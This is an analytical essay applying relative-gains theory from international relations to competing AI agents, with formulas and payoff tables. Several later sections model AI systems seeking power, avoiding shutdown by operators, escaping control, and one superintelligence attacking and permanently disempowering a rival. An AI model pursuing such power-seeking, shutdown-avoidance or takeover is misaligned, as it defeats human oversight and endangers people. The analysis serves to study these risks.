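# Relative gains among AI agents: whether a larger number of rivals makes cooperation easier

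## Relative and absolute gains, and why the number of rivals should matter

In international relations, an absolute gain is what a state receives from a deal or an action, and a relative gain is what it receives compared with its rivals. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists debated whether states care about absolute or relative gains, because the answer bears on how far states can cooperate when no higher authority enforces their promises. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that a concern with relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. A similar question arises for AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals by acting on their own) when they compete for resources but could also benefit from working together.

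Suppose a deal gives agent A 10 units of something useful, such as money or computing power, and gives agent B 15. Without the deal, neither gets anything. If A considers only its own gain, it accepts, because 10 is better than 0. But if A has reason to fear B, it may also consider that the deal moves B 5 units further ahead. If B can later use that lead to put pressure on A, gaining 10 units may not make up for that risk. A may then refuse, leaving both with nothing.

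The Open University's course material *China and the USA* illustrates the same pattern with national income. If China's economy grows faster than the American one, the ratio of American to Chinese income falls, so a government that looks only at the ratio counts China's growth as an American loss even while both countries get richer. The course material also notes that this worry can carry over from one field to another, as when a state gives up gains in trade because it expects the other side to become stronger in security.

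### Anarchy, and what realists and institutionalists disagreed about

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of an authority that can enforce agreements or protect the parties, rather than chaos. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that states under anarchy can still trade, specialise and develop rules, and he cites the older observation that states have usually kept to international law.

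Realists think this lack shapes nearly everything states do. The relevant version of their argument, from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988), is that states are "defensive positionalists" that care more about not falling behind than about gaining as much as possible. Their security ultimately depends on their capabilities relative to those of other states, and today's partner may use its larger gain against them tomorrow. So a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or reduce its commitment if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own absolute gain is large.

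Institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod accepted that states live under anarchy but thought realists were too pessimistic. In their models, each state mainly wants its own gains, and the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating. Their standard illustration was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a blog post by Miller last updated in January 2025, gives typical payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each loses 1; if both defect, each loses 5; if only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, each side loses 3 in total if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect. Players who expect to keep meeting, and don't know which round will be the last, can therefore sustain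 cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Institutions can help by supplying information and making commitments more credible.

Grieco thought that this was wrong about what anarchy does to states. In the deal above, for example, a treaty with perfect monitoring would stop B from cheating, but B would still get 15 and A would get 10.

Miller thinks the dispute is badly posed, and two of his reasons bear on AI agents. The first, which he takes from the political scientist Robert Powell, is that a state's security situation determines how much it cares about relative gains, so a theorist who assumes the concern has assumed what needs explaining. The second is that the institutionalist argument depends on the two sides meeting again, which may not happen if one can eliminate the other. Both points seem right, and both suggest treating the concern as a quantity that varies with what rivals can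 do to each other.

Miller also argues that all gains are relative, because states bargain over divisible goods and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. That's true when the total is fixed, as in a border dispute, but it's less persuasive when a deal creates 25 new units. Miller would call those units a dividend, but we would still have to ask whether A should help create them.

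### A working formula

Under Grieco's verbal rule, a state refuses almost any deal that gives its partner more. He also proposed a graduated rule, in which a state subtracts from its own payoff the gap between its partner's payoff and its own, multiplied by a coefficient $k$ for its sensitivity to such gaps. Lieshout applies this formula to a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. With $k = 0.7$, the first state's result is $25 - 0.7 \times 35 = 0.5$. This is just above zero, so the state accepts a deal it would reject under the verbal rule. Lieshout counts this against Grieco, who meant $k$ to make cooperation harder. The example does show that Grieco was inconsistent, but a measure should let a state accept some lopsided deals and refuse others. Lieshout's own replacement, a weighted mix of a state's own payoff and the difference between the two payoffs, also does this.

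The cases that follow all use one simplified formula in the same spirit:

$$U_i = g_i - r \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

Here $U_i$ is the payoff to agent $i$, or how good the deal is as the agent judges it. The agent's own absolute gain is $g_i$, the number of its rivals is $N$, and the gain of rival $j$ is $g_j$. The sum divided by $N$ is the average gain of all the rivals, including those with no part in the deal. The relative-gains weight $r$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the agent minds its rivals' gains. The agent ignores those gains if $r$ is 0 and cares only about how its own gain compares with their average if $r$ is 1. It accepts a deal if $U_i$, its own gain minus $r$ times the average gain of all its rivals, is above zero.

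For the deal that gives A 10 and B 15, with B as A's only rival, A's payoff is $10 - 15r$:

| A's relative-gains weight $r$ | A's payoff | A's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | accepts |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | accepts |
| 2/3 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.8 | −2 | refuses |
| 1 | −5 | refuses |

B's payoff is $15 - 10r$, where $r$ is B's own weight, and it never falls below 5. B therefore always wants the deal, so whether it happens depends on A.

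With a single rival, the formula is the same as Lieshout's mix if $r$ is the weight he puts on the difference. It also matches Grieco's version up to a change of scale, with $r = k/(1+k)$, so the $k$ of 0.7 in Lieshout's example corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.41. Extending the formula to many rivals by using an average is a simplification, and calculations made with it are illustrations rather than results from the literature on states.

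Lieshout's main objection to Grieco's rule is that it ignores what happens if the state refuses a deal. A state may join an alliance against a common enemy even though it hates that its ally will gain far more, because the enemy would otherwise destroy it. So $g_i$ is the difference between having the deal and not having it. If A would lose 40 units to an enemy without the alliance and nothing with it, A's gain from the alliance is 40, even though A ends up no richer than it is today.

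Realist views give some reason to put $r$ somewhere between the extremes. According to the Open University, even many realists don't hold that states look only at relative capabilities. They think the concern grows in sensitive relationships, above all with a powerful and hostile rival. Grieco thought it never quite reaches zero, even between allies. Lieshout adds that two states that are close together and nearly equal in strength will be sensitive to small gaps, while a state far stronger than its neighbour can safely let the neighbour gain. He argues for this from realist assumptions and offers no measurements, so it's best read as a plausible guess about what changes $r$.

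### What more rivals change

Snidal argues that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, though much less if the situation wasn't already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms. The effect weakens further with more than two competitors, he says, but it may still influence the pattern of cooperation where a few states dominate.

Suppose $r = 1$, the most rivalrous value, and A has ten rivals instead of one. B still gets 15 from its deal with A and the other nine get nothing, so the rivals' average gain is 1.5. The formula then gives A a payoff of 8.5, compared with −5 when B is its only rival. Dilution is this fall in the importance of one rival's gain as the number of rivals rises.

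This result depends on using the average, which needs a justification. One is that B has other rivals too. If B might use its 15 units against any of ten agents, and A is no more likely a target than the rest, then A should expect to bear about a tenth of the harm. This reasoning holds only if rivals spread their attention. If B cares only about A, then A should subtract B's whole gain, and A's payoff returns to −5 however many bystanders there are. Political scientists also dispute the step from two actors to many. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the existing analysis depends on two inaccurate implicit assumptions.

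### Why an AI agent might mind its rivals' gains

An AI agent can end up with a positive $r$ without being given rivalry as a goal. It needn't feel envy either, since the weight only describes how its choices respond to what others get. Without such a goal, a positive $r$ might arise in two ways, which have different consequences.

One reason an agent might care about relative gains is instrumental. It minds a rival's gain only as far as that gain affects something else it is trying to do. Suppose one agent manages a long project, and another pursues a different project that needs the same computers. If the second agent gains resources now, it can later outbid the first, lock it out or get it shut down. An agent that nobody can stop can more easily reach almost any long-running goal, so this reasoning doesn't depend on what the first agent's goal is.

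Let $p$ be the probability that A's and B's aims clash later, and let $c$ be the number of units A then loses for each unit B gained today. A's expected loss from B's gain is $p \times c \times g_B$, so its payoff is $g_A - pc \times g_B$. This is the working formula for one rival, with $r = pc$. If a clash has a 50% chance and $c$ is 0.8, then $r$ is 0.4 and A accepts the 10-against-15 deal with a payoff of 4. If the chance of a clash rises to 90%, $r$ becomes 0.72, A's payoff drops to −0.8, and A refuses.

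The ceiling of 1 on $r$ is a convenience, because $c$ could exceed 1 if an attack that takes few resources wrecks a project that took many. A's own 10 units might also help it defend itself. If A's loss depends on the gap of 5 units instead of on B's full 15, then the same 90% chance of a clash gives $10 - 0.72 \times 5 = 6.4$, and A accepts after all. How much cooperation a given level of danger prevents therefore depends on whether resources are as useful for defence as for attack.

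The other route is a preference for winning for its own sake. Developers sometimes train systems in contests, where the reward depends on beating an opponent. For example, a program that learns chess by playing against itself is rewarded for winning. An agent trained heavily in this way might carry the habit into settings where both sides could gain, and treat a partner's 15 as a defeat. But contest training could equally teach an agent to recognise contests and behave differently outside them, so experiments are needed to find out whether the habit carries over.

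A single refused deal doesn't show whether A has only an instrumental concern about B's gain or wants to win. To find out, one could offer A the same deal but make B's gain harmless, for instance by giving B 15 units of something B can't store, sell or use against anyone. An agent with only an instrumental concern should then accept, since $p \times c$ is now zero, while an agent that wants to win should still refuse.

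The difference also affects which remedies work. A reliable enforcer, or a guarantee that B can't attack, lowers an instrumental $r$ but doesn't change a preference for winning. An agent that wants to come first will watch whichever rival is ahead, so adding nine weak competitors doesn't make the leader's gains less important to it. Dilution is therefore more plausible for agents with the instrumental concern.

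Applying Snidal's model of states to AI agents is an inference, and there seems to be no published work that does so directly. Like states, agents that work for rival governments or have escaped their operators' control would face something like anarchy, with no authority above them to enforce a deal. Agents that work for two companies in one country mostly would not, since courts can enforce contracts between the owners. Other features of AI agents have no good parallel among states. For example, an operator can copy an agent a thousand times overnight, and it's unclear whether the copies should count as a thousand rivals or as one.

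## Two dominant AI systems

Relative gains matter most when an agent has only one rival, because there are no other rivals to dilute that rival's gain. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, control most of the world's computing power, and no government can hold either of them to its promises. With one rival, the working formula becomes $U_A = g_A - r \times g_B$, so A accepts a deal only if its own gain exceeds $r$ times B's gain. B applies the same test to A. If both have the same weight $r$, they will both accept only if

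$$r < \frac{g_A}{g_B} < \frac{1}{r}$$

At $r = 1$, A would have to gain more than B while B gained more than A, so no deal can please both. At $r = 0.8$, the ratio of A's gain to B's must lie between 0.8 to 1 and 1.25 to 1. For a deal that creates 25 units, A's share has to fall within these limits:

| Weight $r$ of both systems | Smallest share for A | Largest share for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | just above 0 | just below 25 |
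| 0.5 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| 1 | none | none |

A and B can still cooperate when the weight is below 1, but only if the split is nearly equal. If they can divide the 25 units as they like, they can take 12.5 each, and both will accept at any $r$ below 1. Cooperation is harder when they can't divide the gains freely. For example, a shared research result might be worth 10 to A and 15 to B. At $r = 0.8$, B would have to hand over a little more than 1.1 units before A agreed, and A would have to trust B to do so.

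A also has to estimate what B gains. Suppose each would actually gain 12.5 units. At $r = 0.8$, A refuses the deal if it thinks B would gain more than 15.6 units, an overestimate of just over 25%. At $r = 0.5$, A refuses only if it overestimates B's gain by more than 100%. Two AI systems that hide their abilities from each other could easily overestimate by just over 25%.

When the weights are unequal, the more rivalrous system gets better terms. If A's weight is 1 and B's is 0.5, both will accept a deal only if A gets more than B but less than twice as much. This gives both systems a reason to exaggerate how much they mind each other's gains. If both convincingly claim a weight of 1, no deal looks acceptable to both, and they get nothing.

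### How rivalry changes the game

So far, each system could only accept or refuse a deal. If the systems can also break a deal after accepting it, a concern with relative gains can change what kind of game they are playing.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. Suppose A and B can pool their computers for a joint project. If both do so, each gains 4, and if both hold back, each gains 2. If only one holds back, it gains 3 and the other gains 0. A's payoffs, after subtracting $r$ times B's gain, are:

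| What the systems do | Gains to A and B | A's payoff at $r = 0$ | At $r = 0.2$ | At $r = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 3 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

At $r = 0$, A does best by cooperating if it expects B to cooperate. At $r = 0.5$, A does better by defecting whatever B does: it gets 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of −1.5 if B defects. A still prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game has changed from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at $r = 0.25$, where A does equally well by cooperating or defecting if B cooperates.

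Cooperation gets harder even below that point. At $r = 0$, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more than 67% likely to do so, but at $r = 0.2$ that threshold rises to about 92%. A modest amount of rivalry can therefore prevent cooperation between systems that both want it, because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

This example is in some tension with Snidal, who argued that relative gains matter much less when the underlying game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma. But the result depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gave each side 10 instead of 4, the game would remain a stag hunt until $r$ reached 0.7. Snidal's claim can hold for most such games but fail in one where exploiting a partner is almost as good as cooperating with it.

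Repeating the game helps A and B cooperate, though less as $r$ rises. Suppose they repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector and 0 to its victim. Each threatens to defect forever if the other ever defects. How well this threat works depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. $\delta$ can also represent the chance that there will be a next round.

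With the relative-gains weight included, cooperating pays $3 - 3r$ each round. Defecting pays 5 once and then $1 - r$ in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3-3r}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta(1-r)}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq (2+3r)/(4+r)$:

| Weight $r$ | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Expected number of rounds, if $\delta$ is the chance of another round |
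| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 1 | none below 1 | no finite number |

Rivalry makes exploiting the partner more attractive, since the partner's loss counts in the defector's favour, and it makes permanent mutual defection less of a punishment. At $r = 1$, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a payoff of 0, so the threat of permanent defection doesn't deter exploitation. The game allows no harsher threat, because a player can always secure at least the mutual-defection payoff by defecting.

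These figures also assume that both players survive a betrayal, which is the assumption Miller objected to. For example, if $r$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30. If a defector collects 5 in every later round after eliminating its partner, but only 1 per round after failing to, defection is worth $14 + 36e$, where $e$ is the chance of eliminating the partner. Defection then beats cooperation once $e$ exceeds about 44%, even if neither system cares about relative gains.

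### When a gain becomes a threat

The calculations with a positive $r$ took that weight as given. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) is the source of Miller's point that the concern itself needs explaining. It uses a simple game to trace the concern to the constraints that states face rather than to their preferences. The concern depends above all on whether a state can turn a gain into force at an acceptable cost. Many of the differences between realists and institutionalists are then special cases of the same model.

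A made-up example shows how this could work for two AI systems that care only about their own resources. Each starts with 50 units. The familiar deal would give A 10 and B 15, leaving them with 60 and 65. If they fight, the winner takes all 125 units, and B's chance of winning is

$$\frac{b^m}{a^m+b^m}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two systems' resources and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. This is a common way to model conflict in economics.

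If $m = 1$, B wins 52% of the time and can expect 65 units from a fight. It already has 65 units, so any cost of fighting would deter it. Powell (1996) similarly argues that when the existing division of benefits between states roughly matches the distribution of power, a state would gain too little from using force to cover the cost of fighting.

But if $m = 10$, the same 5-unit lead gives B a 69% chance of winning. B can then expect about 86 units from a fight, 21 more than it has. If fighting costs B less than 21 units, B will attack after the deal, leaving A with an expected 39 units at most. A had 50 before the deal, so it should refuse. If fighting would cost B 30 units, B won't attack and A should accept. The cost of fighting changes A's decision even though A's goals are the same in both cases.

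Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, finds a related limit on arms control. Two states in his model can cooperate by restraining their military competition, but a "war constraint" prevents them from cutting their arms so far that attacking becomes the better choice.

The resources an AI system would gain from a deal seem unusually easy to convert into force. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains the concern among states by noting that a government can spend new wealth on schools or on military technology. A system with more computing power could make a similar choice, perhaps within hours, between running a useful service and searching for flaws in its rival's software. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a state with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its adversaries' AI development and build up a decisive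 economic and eventually military advantage. That claim is about very large leads, so it doesn't imply that 5 extra units would be dangerous.

The cost of fighting is harder to guess. A system that fights might lose data centres it needs, lose a valuable trading partner, or prompt its human operators to shut it down. If both systems depend on the same power grid or chip supply, a fight could destroy much of what the winner hoped to take. In the formula, this raises the cost of fighting and lowers the effective $r$.

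Some threats also endanger both sides at once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), using a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether pausing is rational for both depends on the winner's advantage and on uncertainty about the technology, and mutual restraint is most common when the two are nearly even. If two AI systems faced a shared danger like this, avoiding it would benefit both about equally, so a deal to avoid it would pass the relative-gains test at any weight below 1.

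### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

In the fighting example, a lead is a larger stock of resources. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead define a lead as a head start, in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model concerns artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad abilities) that plan ahead and seek power. In the model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.

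The model starts with the leader's "takeoff", the period between its creation and the point at which it is acting on its own and able to attack or defend. The second system begins the same process later, and the delay is the lag time. Attack time is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack after its takeoff, and defence time is the equivalent for a defence. Takeoff takes equally long for both systems, so it cancels out. The leader prevails if

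$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag time} + \text{defence time}$$

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If the second system lags by 15 days, its defence will be ready 35 days after the leader's takeoff ends. The attack comes on day 30, so the leader wins even though defending is faster than attacking. With a lag of 5 days, the defence is ready on day 25 and both systems survive. The outcome changes at a lag of 10 days.

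A small lead also becomes more dangerous as the systems get faster. If the lag stays at 5 days but both systems plan and act three times as fast, an attack takes 10 days and the defence is ready after about 11.7 (the 5-day lag plus about 6.7 days), so the leader wins. Conversely, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that limiting the systems' access to resources could lengthen both attack and defence, making the same lag matter less.

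Although the model isn't about trade, it helps to show when A should mind B's gain. Let B be the leader, with the 5-day lag and the original attack time of 30 days and defence time of 20 days. A is safe without a deal. Suppose a deal in computing power would cut B's attack time to 22 days and A's defence time to 18. A's defence would then be ready on day 23, a day too late, so A should refuse even though both systems become more capable. If the deal cut B's attack time only to 24 days, A would remain safe. The danger from B's gain may therefore rise suddenly at a threshold, whereas a constant $r$ assumes that each extra unit matters equally. A may not need to refuse if the deal also cut its defence time to 15 days, because it would then be safe in either case.

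Nobody knows how long the lag, attack and defence would last. In an illustration by *Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein*, the lag probably lasts months while attack and defence take days, and an attack has at least a 92% chance of succeeding. But that figure depends on the probabilities they chose. With an average lag of 15 days, attack time of 30 days and defence time of 3 days, the chance is about 0.3%.

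Attackers may have the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours offence, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Critical infrastructure can run on unpatched software for years, though the paper notes that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. An advanced AI system could presumably keep its own code well patched, but the power stations it relies on may be much easier to attack.

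Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that the advantage may shift towards defence as both sides invest more. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that they find the same one. A defender that finds and fixes all 100 can't be attacked through any of them. Two very capable systems with plenty of time might therefore be safer from each other than two weaker ones, if neither attacks before the other has finished patching.

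### Would the leader attack, or bargain?

The simple model rests on eight assumptions. There are only two systems, they know which of them is ahead, the leader can attack and the laggard can defend, and each does so as soon as possible. An attack works if and only if the target hasn't finished its defence. Each system acts only once, neither knows what the other has chosen, and they can't avoid conflict through bargaining.

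The paper relaxes the first four assumptions. A leader that can choose whether to attack compares the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60 and a failed attack 0. The leader should then attack if its chance of success exceeds 60%. If trade raises the value of peace to 80, that chance must exceed 80%. But if peace is still worth 60 and a failed attack leaves the leader with 50, a chance above 20% is enough. Large absolute gains from cooperation can therefore make an attack less likely, even between rivals.

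Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless expect the leading system to attack in almost every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They think victory is worth far more than peace, since a surviving rival may interfere with the leader's plans or eventually overtake it. This seems too strong as a general rule, because the value of victory over peace depends on how much the leader would lose by giving up trade and how likely the rival is to interfere. Simulated crises between pairs of language models offer some evidence on how readily such systems escalate.

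The authors think that letting either system attack or defend changes little. The laggard's attack can succeed only if its attack time plus its lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the laggard risks being disabled first. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. A system that might be the laggard has less chance of winning and more reason to defend itself, so hiding which system is ahead could make both more cautious. Adding rivals also changes the problem, because a system seeking sole control would have to disable all of them.

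The assumption that the systems won't bargain is the easiest to doubt. Fighting uses up resources, so there is usually some division that both sides would prefer to war (Powell, 2006). Suppose 100 units are at stake, the leader has an 80% chance of winning them, and each side would use up 10 units fighting. The leader expects a net 70 from a fight and the laggard a net 10. Any peaceful split that gives the leader between 70 and 90 is better for both.

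Appealing to anarchy doesn't answer this objection. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that anarchy alone doesn't explain why leaders fail to negotiate a settlement that avoids the costs of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on two conditions from his work that could prevent such a settlement. The sides may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a bargain.

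They think both conditions would hold between a leading AI system and a laggard. After receiving a concession, the leader could still gain by attacking. If its advantage keeps growing, it may also demand more later. In the example above, the leader might accept 75 units this year, but if its chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 80 from a fight next year. The laggard would then have to make another concession. It might even prefer to fight before it falls further behind. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even though fighting is wasteful.

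Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its promise. They also say that systems designed to tell the truth and keep bargains wouldn't be expected-utility maximisers, but a system could assign high value to honesty and still maximise expected utility. The harder problem is how a rival could know that the system has such values.

AI systems might be able to solve that problem in ways that states cannot. They could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a third system to enforce their agreement. But access to a system's code may not reveal what the system will do. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures would be especially likely between AI and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AI systems might understand each other better than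 humans understand either of them, but a system that could inspect its rival could also more easily find flaws to attack.

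## Many equal AI agents making deals in pairs

With only two AI systems, a high relative-gains weight leaves little room for a deal. There is more room when many agents of equal strength make deals in pairs and each deal leaves the resources of the bystanders (the agents with no part in it) unchanged.

This resembles the case that Snidal modelled. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes his model as two states cooperating while one or more others stay outside. The summary criticizes him for drawing very general conclusions from this restricted case, and claims that they fail for goods that benefit everyone. Such goods are a separate problem from deals in pairs.

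Snidal published a second paper in 1991, *International Cooperation among Relative Gains Maximizers*. The relative gains maximizers in its title are actors that want only to do better than others, which the working formula represents with $r = 1$. The derivation below uses that formula rather than Snidal's model.

### Why a partner's gain counts for less

If A makes a deal with B, and A's other rivals get nothing, the sum of the rivals' gains is simply B's gain. The working formula becomes

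$$U_A = g_A - \frac{r}{N} \times g_B$$

where $N$ is still the number of A's rivals, one less than the number of agents. B's payoff has the same form. If both have the same weight $r$, they will both accept when

$$\frac{r}{N} < \frac{g_A}{g_B} < \frac{N}{r}$$

With three agents, A has two rivals. Even at $r = 1$ it will accept any deal that gives it more than half of what B gets, so the split can be almost as lopsided as 1 to 2. With eleven agents it can approach 1 to 10. For a deal that creates 25 units, the limits at $r = 1$ are:

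| Number of agents | Weight on the partner's gain | Smallest share for A | Largest share for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 22.7 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 24.8 |

The first few bystanders account for most of the drop in the weight on B's gain. A third agent halves it, while an eleventh lowers it only from 0.11 to 0.10. At $r = 1$, A rejects the deal that gives A 10 and B 15 if there are no bystanders, but accepts it if there is one, because A's payoff is then 2.5.

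Dilution also makes mistakes matter less, so agents that can't measure each other's gains well could still trade. At $r = 0.8$, when B was A's only rival, A would refuse an equal split of 25 units if it overestimated B's gain by just over 25%. With eleven agents, A would refuse only if it thought B was gaining more than 156 units.

Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, quotes Grieco's view that international arrangements may collapse because the partners failed to share gains and costs in a balanced way. If having many rivals dilutes concern about relative gains, partners can accept considerable imbalance in a deal.

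But having more rivals only helps with deals that create something new. It doesn't help two agents divide something they already have. If A and B both claim a data centre, and a settlement would move 5 units from B to A, B loses from the settlement however many other agents there are. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller counts even access to another country's market as an existing good to be divided.

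### What happens to a pair that refuses

A pair that turns down a deal may also fall behind others that make one. Take four agents, A, B, C and D, all with $r = 1$. A and B can make a deal that gives them 12.5 units each, and so can C and D. A's payoffs are:

| | C and D refuse their deal | C and D make their deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B refuse | 0 | −8.3 |
| A and B make their deal | 8.3 | 0 |

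Whatever C and D do, A's payoff is 8.3 higher if it deals with B. If both pairs deal, relative positions don't change, so all four payoffs are 0, just as if nobody had dealt. But competition over relative position has, in effect, pushed the agents into cooperating, and each now has 12.5 more units in absolute terms.

C and D's deal hurts A but gives it no further reason to deal with B, because the difference between dealing and refusing is 8.3 in both columns. In the formula, A's decision changes only if its refusal affects what other agents do.

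A larger number of rivals will often make cooperation easier, because B can look for another partner. Suppose A refuses 10 units because B would get 15, and B then makes the same deal with C. B still gets 15 units, C gets 10, and A gets nothing. With eleven agents and $r = 1$, A's payoff is −2.5, compared with 8.5 if it had accepted. Lieshout's advice to compare a deal with what would happen without it matters a lot here, because A's refusal doesn't stop B from gaining if C is willing to make the same deal.

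This may give B a strong bargaining position. If there are three agents and only B can supply something the deal needs, A and C will bid against each other. At $r = 1$, A should accept even 1 of the 25 units if it expects C to take the deal otherwise, since A's payoff is −11 if it takes the deal and −12.5 if C does. Rivalry between A and C then makes cooperation with B very easy, though on terms that A would not accept if it were alone with B. If the agents are interchangeable, B doesn't have this advantage, because A and C could deal with each other and leave B out.

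### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma again

Dilution also changes the incentive to break a deal. Between two systems, a weight of $r = 0.5$ turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and made cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma harder to sustain. Both results change if A and B play the same games among bystanders whose gains don't depend on the outcome:

| Number of agents, at $r = 0.5$ | A's payoff from mutual cooperation in the stag hunt | How likely B must be to cooperate before A should | Lowest discount factor in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
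| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | A should always defect | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 87% | 0.60 |
| 11 | 3.8 | 72% | 0.53 |

A lone defector's payoff in the stag hunt is 3 in every row, because its partner gains nothing. With three agents, A therefore does equally well by cooperating or defecting against a cooperative B. With four, it does better by cooperating, and the game is a stag hunt again. A still needs to be confident that B will cooperate, but with eleven agents the required confidence is close to the 67% needed without rivalry.

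Adding agents changes the repeated game most when the agents are most rivalrous. At $r = 1$, two agents can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor below 1. With a third agent as a bystander, the minimum discount factor falls to 0.78, and with eleven agents to 0.56.

These figures assume that A keeps meeting B. In a larger population, A might rarely deal with the same partner twice, which would weaken the threat of retaliation. Suppose A faces one of its ten rivals at random in each round, and only the agent that A cheated retaliates. At $r = 0.5$, cooperation then requires a discount factor of about 0.92, so these agents need more patience than the two systems on their own, despite the dilution. If every agent learns about the betrayal and retaliates, the requirement falls back to 0.53. So agents that change partners often would need a reliable public record of who kept their deals.

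Milner reports that Snidal and Axelrod both used simulations to show that the prisoner's dilemma produces more conflict as players care less about the future.

Milner also points out an ambiguity in the idea that the number of actors affects cooperation. The number could include everyone who could cooperate, only those who negotiate, or only those who end up agreeing. This distinction makes Snidal's conclusion compatible with the argument of some political scientists that negotiation is easier with few participants. Dilution depends on the number of rivals, while the difficulty of negotiating, monitoring and punishing depends mostly on the number of participants. A deal between A and B has only two negotiators, however many rivals they have, so deals in pairs are probably the most favourable case for Snidal's argument.

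### Does an agent compare itself with the average rival?

These results depend almost entirely on the division by $N$, which is the assumption most worth doubting. An agent might add up its rivals' gains instead of averaging them, or look only at the strongest rival.

If A adds up its rivals' gains, its payoff from a deal with B is $g_A - r \times g_B$, as if the two were alone. For an agent with an instrumental concern, the choice between adding and averaging depends on how the danger from B changes as the number of agents grows. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of a clash made A refuse the 10-against-15 deal. If that chance is spread evenly over B's ten rivals, the chance of a clash with A is 9% and A's payoff rises to 8.9. But if B is 90% likely to clash with each of them, A's payoff doesn't change.

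There is a reason to think that AI agents might be closer to the second situation than states are. An army sent against one neighbour can't be in another country at the same time. A flaw that B finds in widely used software may work against every agent that runs it, and B can copy the attack at almost no cost. More targets then don't make A much safer. Suppose B can use a fraction $f$ of its gain against all its rivals at once and must divide the rest equally between them. The weight on B's gain becomes

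$$r \times \left(f + \frac{1-f}{N}\right)$$

With eleven agents, $r = 1$ and $f = 0.5$, the weight is 0.55. A would accept the 10-against-15 deal, but its payoff would be 1.75 instead of 8.5. Adding rivals can't bring the weight below $rf$, which is 0.5 here. Agents that run different software would lower $f$, so variety among the agents may matter as much as their number.

A's other option is to watch only the strongest rival, as an agent that wants to come first would. A then subtracts $r$ times any rise in the largest total held by any rival. If all the agents start with 50 units, a deal that gives A 10 and B 15 makes B the strongest at 65, and A subtracts $15r$. If D already has 65 units, the same deal only brings B level with D, so A subtracts nothing. If B gained 20 instead, it would overtake D by 5, and A would subtract only $5r$.

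At $r = 1$, A's payoff from the 10-against-15 deal is:

| Number of agents | Average of rivals' gains | Sum of rivals' gains | Strongest rival, all start with 50 | Strongest rival, a bystander already has 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −5 | not possible |
| 3 | 2.5 | −5 | −5 | 10 |
| 11 | 8.5 | −5 | −5 | 10 |

When agents compare themselves with their strongest rival, dilution is therefore weaker but does not always disappear. A would deal freely with agents that lag behind, but carefully with the leader or any agent the deal would make the leader. Among equals, the first lopsided deal is as hard to make as it would be between two agents alone, because it would put one of them in the lead. Once C and D have made such a deal, A and B can make the same one without changing who is strongest.

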